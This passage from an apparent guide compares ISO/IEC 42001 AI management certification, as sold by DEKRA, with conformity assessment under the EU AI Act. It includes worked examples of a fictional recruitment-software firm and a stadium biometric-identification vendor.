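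Sampling works well for that kind of failure but badly for isolated ones. The auditors would have found the missing monitoring whichever customers they picked. But if they had chosen their eight releases at random, they would have had only a one-in-three chance of picking the single untested patch. If three of the 24 releases had been untested, the chance of picking at least one would have been 72 percent. An isolated lapse can still do harm, since an untested release could wrongly reject an applicant.

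Narrow scopes are another weakness. DNV certified the Chinese device maker HONOR for five applications with AI functions on its MagicOS operating system, so a customer learns nothing from the certificate about HONOR's other AI applications. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. That should prevent the invented firm from leaving out the team that prepares its training data, but probably not from leaving out the interview chatbot. An employer who bought both products could easily assume that the certificate covered both.

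The client also sets many of the targets, such as the invented firm's 80 percent threshold. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the client has achieved the objectives of its AI management system, but modest objectives are easier to achieve. The certificate is a good reason to expect that the firm has bias test results, and an employer who wants to know how the software treats different groups should ask for them.

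## The certificate and product conformity under the EU AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organization's management system, while the EU AI Act regulates individual AI systems. Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, the provider (the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A provider with twenty high-risk systems must do this for each one, regardless of how many its certificate covers.

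Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself, covering risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system. Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment, the Act's term for checking that these requirements are met.

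### Who assesses what

Providers assess their own systems, without an outside body, for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Article 43 prescribes this procedure, called internal control and set out in Annex VI, for every listed use except biometrics. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the other requirements. It also confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation.

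A provider of biometric systems can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are European standards made at the European Commission's request, and common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. If the provider has not fully applied either, a notified body, a certifier that a member state has designated for this work, must assess its quality management system and technical documentation under Annex VII.

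AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, lift or toy, follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. It counts as high-risk only if that law requires a third party to assess the product. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, object that this rule ignores any risk the AI itself adds. All four work for DAkkS but write in their own names. One of their examples is custom-made software that informs life-or-death medical decisions. Medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment, so the high-risk rules don't apply to the AI in them.

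Jacobs and colleagues also found that many product procedures include no audit of the quality management system. A week after their article appeared, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends Article 43 so that assessments under product law must also cover the Article 17 quality management system, with later surveillance. Manufacturers can still assess their own products where product law allows it, but only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system.

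The same regulation takes machinery out of Article 43. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Vehicles were already outside Article 43, so its procedures don't apply to the AI in cars, which are DEKRA's oldest line of business. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks all the changes in the text of the Act.

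The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it by 16 months because standards and national authorities weren't ready. DEKRA's service page, *EU AI Act Accreditation*, still gave the old date in July 2026. In a March press release, DEKRA (2026) urged manufacturers to get certified before "the August 2026 deadline", which was correct at the time.

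### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity

A provider that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that public authorities then have to prove that the provider does not comply. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* confirms that the presumption depends on the standard being cited in the EU's Official Journal.

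ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. According to the European Commission, its "goals and definitions are not aligned" with the quality management system that the Act requires. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can help or hinder an organization's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A possible six-month delay to a product launch is therefore a risk under the standard but not under the Act.

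Europe's adoption of the standard as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 did not change this. A harmonised standard under the Act must fulfil a request from the Commission, which then reviews the standard and decides whether to cite it.

The Commission requested a different standard for Article 17, EN 18286:2026, which the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

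The Commission's request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, not Article 17. But the European Union's 2026 regulation refers to a presumption of conformity with obligations in the part of the Act that contains Article 17. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, also describes the draft as intended to give a presumption for that article. Authorities will very probably accept that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

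### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 compared

Both standards call for documented responsibilities, control of data and records of tests. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes the draft of EN 18286 as translating Article 17 into controls that organizations can implement and audit. The right-hand column below therefore follows Article 17.

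| Point | ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 17 and EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Any organization that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of AI systems |
| What it must cover | The scope the client chooses | Every high-risk AI system the provider puts on the EU market |
| Purpose | Directing and controlling the organization's AI work | Complying with the Act |
| Risk | The organization sets its own criteria | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
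| Testing | The organization defines its measures and criteria | Tests before, during and after development, at a stated frequency |
| Changes to a system | Plan and control changes | Also identify changes that require a new conformity assessment |
| After sale | Monitor the system in operation | Run the post-market monitoring system that Article 72 requires |
| Serious incidents | Plan how to tell users | Report to the authorities, normally within 15 days |
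| Leaving things out | The client may exclude controls if it gives reasons | All 13 elements of Article 17 are compulsory |
| Legal effect under the Act | None | Presumption of conformity |

DEKRA could fairly sell ISO/IEC 42001 certification as preparation for the Act, but not as evidence of compliance with it. A certified provider can reuse much of its work in the quality management system that Article 17 requires. Records of where data came from, test reports, supplier agreements and training records need little change, and internal audits can continue once the provider adds Article 17 to what they check.

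The risk assessment needs more work. The provider has to separate risks to people from risks to the business, and reduce the risks to people to a level that is acceptable under both the Act and its own criteria. The provider's impact assessments are a good place to start, because they already consider the people the system affects.

A company that sells high-risk AI mainly in the EU and has not yet started on either standard should probably begin with EN 18286. ISO/IEC 42001 makes more sense as a first step for companies that only use AI, or whose customers ask for the certificate.

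### DEKRA's product route

DEKRA has a separate service for the Act. On 10 March 2026 it announced that the RvA had accredited it to assess three kinds of biometric system. Remote biometric systems identify people at a distance without their active participation. Emotion recognition systems infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric categorization systems sort people by physical traits or behaviour. The Act bans some uses of these systems, such as most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and certification can't make those uses lawful.

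Certifiers of management systems, including those that certify to ISO/IEC 42001, work under ISO/IEC 17021-1. For accreditation under Annex VII, European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the association reasons that Annex VII involves "more than just a QMS audit", because the certifier also assesses a system's technical documentation. The preference isn't legally binding, but it makes sense, because someone who can judge whether a company follows its test procedure can't necessarily judge whether a face recognition system is accurate enough.

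DEKRA says it is "authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on these systems. Accreditation alone does not give it that authority under the Act. The European Union's 2026 regulation explicitly allows only designated bodies to carry out the third-party assessments, and only for the types of AI system that their designation covers. Neither the press release nor the service page mentions a designation, identifies the DEKRA company that holds the accreditation, or states whether the accreditation is temporary.

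DEKRA promises an "EU Certificate of Conformity" to clients that pass, but the certificate satisfies Annex VII only if a notified body issues it. Before signing a contract, manufacturers should therefore check the RvA's register for the accreditation and the Commission's NANDO database for the designation.

DEKRA also offers training and testing for biometric systems. Article 31 prohibits consultancy, as do the rules for management system certification, so a manufacturer that wants DEKRA to assess its system should not ask DEKRA to help design its controls.

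Bodies already notified under certain product laws, including the law on medical devices, can temporarily assess high-risk AI in those products without being designated under the Act, if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. This arrangement would apply to any DEKRA company that is a notified body for medical devices. It doesn't cover stand-alone biometric systems, which are outside those product laws.

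The preamble describes the shortcut as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for AI in products apply. But the amended Article 43 sets a deadline only for applications. A medical device manufacturer that plans to use DEKRA in late 2028 should ask whether DEKRA's designation will be in place by then.

### What the job-screening firm must still do

The fictional Dutch firm from the previous section receives its certificate for its applicant-ranking software on 6 September 2027, less than three months before the Act's rules for Annex III start to apply. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, and the firm can't rely on the Act's exemption for minor tasks because the software profiles people. Its interview chatbot is also high-risk if it evaluates applicants' answers. The firm could leave the chatbot out of its certificate, but the Act would still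 apply to it.

If a firm put a system on the market before 2 December 2027, the rules apply to it only once the system's design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, the firm must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A firm that issues 24 releases a year is unlikely to keep this exemption for long.

The firm must first extend its management system to all 13 elements of Article 17. It already has test procedures, data records and named responsibilities, but still needs a strategy for regulatory compliance, a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, and a post-market monitoring plan. The monthly check of selection rates, which it had to fix to get its certificate, could become the core of that plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for post-market monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

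With 200 staff, the firm probably counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise. It could then use a simplified form for its technical documentation. If it has no partner or linked companies, it could also meet some elements of Article 17 in a simplified way.

The firm then has to assess the software itself. DEKRA's auditors accepted the firm's 80 percent threshold for selection rates. That figure resembles a rule of thumb from American employment guidance, but EU discrimination law has no equivalent safe threshold. The firm must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and a release that scores 82 percent could still have such a bias.

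To test for some kinds of bias, the firm may need sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity. A new Article 4a allows providers to process such data if no other data would be adequate and they follow strict safeguards. One safeguard is that no other party may access the data. On a literal reading, this would stop a visiting auditor from looking at the data.

When the software passes, the firm signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system in the EU database. It then repeats the assessment for the chatbot. Neither product needs a notified body, so DEKRA's voluntary audit may be the only independent check on the firm's work before the software goes on sale. This is a good reason to keep the certificate, even though it doesn't count towards conformity under the Act.

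### What a maker of remote biometric identification must still do

Suppose a manufacturer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from DEKRA sells software that identifies banned visitors in stadium camera footage. Data protection law may restrict or forbid this use, even if the software complies with the AI Act.

The manufacturer would like to use internal control, but this requires harmonised standards or common specifications for the system itself. EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management, so it isn't enough. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* calls it the first standard in support of the Act, with others to follow on subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging. If the manufacturer wants to sell before the Commission has cited the necessary standards, and there are no common specifications, it needs a notified body.

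The manufacturer must choose a notified body with the right designation. The European Union's 2026 regulation introduces a code for each type of biometric system and further codes for the underlying technology. For this software, the manufacturer should look for AIB 0201, which covers remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204, which covers machine learning on images and video. If DEKRA has no designation, or has one that doesn't cover this kind of system, the manufacturer must use another notified body.

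The notified body first assesses the quality management system against Article 17. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help the manufacturer find its evidence, but it doesn't replace any part of this assessment. The notified body then examines the technical documentation. It can get full access to the training, validation and test data where necessary. It can also ask for more tests, and must run its own if the manufacturer's don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can request access to the trained model and its parameters.

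Some requirements apply only to remote identification. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before the stadium acts on it, and the software must make this possible. The software must also log each period of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. ISO/IEC 42001 has no control devoted to human oversight, so a certified manufacturer might have built software that lets a single guard act on an alert.

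If the system fails because of its training data, the manufacturer must retrain it before applying again. If it passes, the certificate is valid for up to four years, and the notified body audits the quality management system periodically. The manufacturer must also tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the manufacturer has to tell DEKRA only about major changes to its management system.

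If the manufacturer wants to supply the system to the police, a market surveillance authority replaces the commercial notified body. If the manufacturer built the software on its own general-purpose AI model, it applies instead to the Commission, which entrusts the assessment to a notified body that the manufacturer pays directly.
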